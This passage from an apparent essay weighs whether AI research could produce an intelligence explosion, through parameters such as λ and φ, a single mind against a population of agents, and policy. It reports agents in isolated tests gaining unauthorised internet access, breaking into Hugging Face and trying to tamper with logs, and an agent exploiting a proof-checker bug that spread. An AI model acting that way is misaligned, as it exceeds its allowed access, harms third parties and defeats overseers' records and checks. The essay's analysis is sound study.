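Each doubling of A takes less time than the one before if λ + φ is more than 1, and more time if it is less than 1. If φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.4, the sum is 0.9 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. If λ is 0.75 instead, the sum is 1.25 and each doubling takes about 16% less time. So the amount of duplicated effort can by itself determine whether there is an explosion.

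Chan and colleagues use the ratio λ / (1 − φ), which, when φ is below 1, is above 1 in the same cases. They cite work by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. But the estimates are very uncertain, and the 90% intervals for two of the three areas extend below 1.

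These estimates also imply a λ of about 1.4 on average, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. Ord and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) both assume that λ is at most 1. Perhaps researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way, as the relational picture would suggest. Another possible explanation is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates may include gains that came from it.

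Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* treats it as a separate input alongside labour. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, a million AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for the same computers, and the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion.

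Ord points out that in this version of the equation, the number of AI researchers rises but none of them has to become more intelligent, so he calls the result a "labour explosion". Many current forecasts therefore describe a growing population rather than the single enormous mind that Evans and colleagues reject. Someone could accept everything Evans and colleagues say about intelligence and still expect an explosion, driven by a society of AI researchers instead of Good's machine.

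The choice between the two models would mainly change what forecasters measure. If intelligence is an amount inside each mind, they should track how capable the best AI model is. If it depends more on relations among minds, they should also track how many instances a company runs and how well these work together. Neither approach resolves Reed's objection that researchers in a data centre get little practice at anything outside it, since A measures only software.

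Ord adds that a model of growing intelligence would need an agreed scale for intelligence, which nobody has. But a forecast that ability will grow past every limit by some date holds on both an ordinary scale and a logarithmic one. Ord thinks such growth is unlikely because the rounds of improvement would have to keep getting shorter, with no minimum length. He finds it more plausible that growth will speed up, settle at a fast but steady percentage rate and eventually level off.

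### Policy for one mind or for many

Evans and colleagues believe that expecting a single giant mind leads to bad policy, because it produces rules to prevent "a technology that may never exist". They would rather govern the relations among billions of people and AI agents. Developers now train models largely on human ratings of their answers, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt this method can work for billions of agents, and propose "institutional alignment" instead.

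Their template is a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are defined, whoever fills them. Agents would need similar roles and rules, and people would fill some of the roles. Governments would also need their own AI systems to check those used by companies and by other branches of government. For example, a labour department's AI could examine a company's hiring program for bias, and a court's AI could check whether the executive branch's risk assessments meet constitutional standards.

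But much of the policy now aimed at AI companies would apply equally whether there is one giant mind or 20 million minds. IFP, an American policy institute, reports that in July 2026 over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does, and governments to consider having outsiders test powerful systems before companies use them internally. Such rules make sense because a few companies own the best models and the computers that run them.

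#### A coordinated population

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give reasons in *From AGI to ASI* to take a population of AIs as seriously as a single superintelligence. The team includes Legg and Hutter, whose universal intelligence score places every agent on one scale. They use that score as an informal guide, but they say that one superintelligence could consist of millions of instances. They also compare superintelligence with a group of people, since it should outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

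One of their four routes to superintelligence starts with many agents of roughly human ability. These agents could divide up work as a company does and solve problems that none of them could solve alone. Unlike a human chief executive, an AI one could communicate with every employee directly, so its company would need fewer layers of management. The savings from specialisation could pay for more agents, which could specialise further. So organisations of AIs might become much more intelligent than a person even if no individual AI did.

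Genewein and colleagues admit that nobody knows how far this would work. Groups of agents today often gain speed by working in parallel rather than by specialising, and it is unclear how much copies of one model can add to one another. They cite an estimate that the AI population could grow 25-fold each year. With λ at 0.4, that growth would multiply the pace of research by about 3.6 each year, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

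Chan and colleagues describe an incident that shows a population of agents can be dangerous without being a superintelligence. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Keeping AI weak by isolating each agent therefore requires preventing the agents from finding one another.

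A 2026 perspective from RAND, an American research institute, goes further and claims that a distributed superintelligence is already here. It argues that millions of models and agents together can do things no single model can, and that rules for a few leading companies don't cover models anyone can download and run. The point about rules is a good one whether or not this population is superintelligent. It is less clear that the population does better at anything than the best model working alone, since the agents on MoltBook mostly ignored the questions researchers posted. The population could still do great harm, because many agents can act in many places at once.

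#### Collective stupidity

The network scientist Petter Holme replied to Evans and colleagues in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He objects that groups can become more stupid as well as more intelligent, and that the two tendencies might now be in balance. If so, people's collective intelligence produced the knowledge that AI learned from, but neither people nor groups of AI agents could get much further. Holme says nobody knows yet whether this or the more hopeful account is true.

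In the research equation, collective stupidity would mean a low or even negative λ. If λ were negative, adding researchers would slow research down. Something like this happened in Minecraft, where every team did worse than a single agent. But with the right instructions, the agents in the clinic did much better than the single coordinator, so a group's bad results needn't be permanent.

Holme's other evidence is that science gets less and less return on its effort. This could be because scientists get in one another's way or because the remaining discoveries are harder, and historical data don't easily separate the two. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows how the record of the American economy suggests a φ of about −2.1 if extra researchers never duplicate work, but about −1.4 if they sometimes do (λ = 0.75), because crowding then accounts for part of the slowdown. The difference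 matters for AI because better organisation could reduce crowding but wouldn't make the remaining discoveries easier.

Holme also thinks people should stop arguing from analogies with human society, because AI agents may develop quite differently. That argument weakens some optimistic forecasts, but also the assumption that courts and auditors will work among AI agents as they do among people. For example, a court's AI can't check the executive branch's AI very well if both run on the same model and miss the same things.

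Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment that still gives some support to the case for institutions. A group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread, which is the kind of stupidity Holme worries about. Other agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and then organised a boycott. The researchers thought these agents could have stopped the cheating if they had been able to punish it or reach someone who could intervene.

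### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The best public evidence from inside a company is Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon, which the Russian technology site ixbt.com summarises in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI research as a whole. People still had to contribute to about 88% of code changes, and they remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

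DeepMind also tracks its models' progress with an index built from 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, about 30% faster than the previous 0.091, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. The judgement about research as a whole is weaker evidence than the index because it rested on a survey of only 12 senior staff.

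In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave the Financial Times a more enthusiastic account. He credited the recent leap in Gemini's abilities to AI helping to improve its successors (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026), and gave the same explanation for the faster pace of development (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, 2026). But the interview gave no figure for the size of the effect (unwire.hk, *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督*, 2026).

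DeepMind may have made progress between the two accounts, since it released more models in November. But Google co-founder Sergey Brin had already said in October, the same week as the report, that Gemini was helping to create the next Gemini. AI can do much of the work without making progress faster. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need that help just to keep progress steady.

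Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic that also measure how much work AI does rather than how fast research goes. The share of research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

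These figures don't favour either model of intelligence. Research could speed up because each AI model is more able, because companies run more copies or because the copies work together better, and a single figure for overall progress can't separate these causes. People still direct the work, as Evans and colleagues would expect of mixed groups of people and AI. But if intelligence belongs to individual minds, we would also expect people to direct the work while AI is worse than they are at choosing what to study. The figures also can't show whether an isolated machine would plateau, because none of these systems works in isolation.

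Companies could get much better evidence by giving the same research problem to 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of one model, with enough computing power for all their experiments. If ten times as many copies made about 2.5 times as much progress, λ would be 0.4. They could then repeat the test with copies that can't communicate, and again with a single, more capable model that uses the same total computation.
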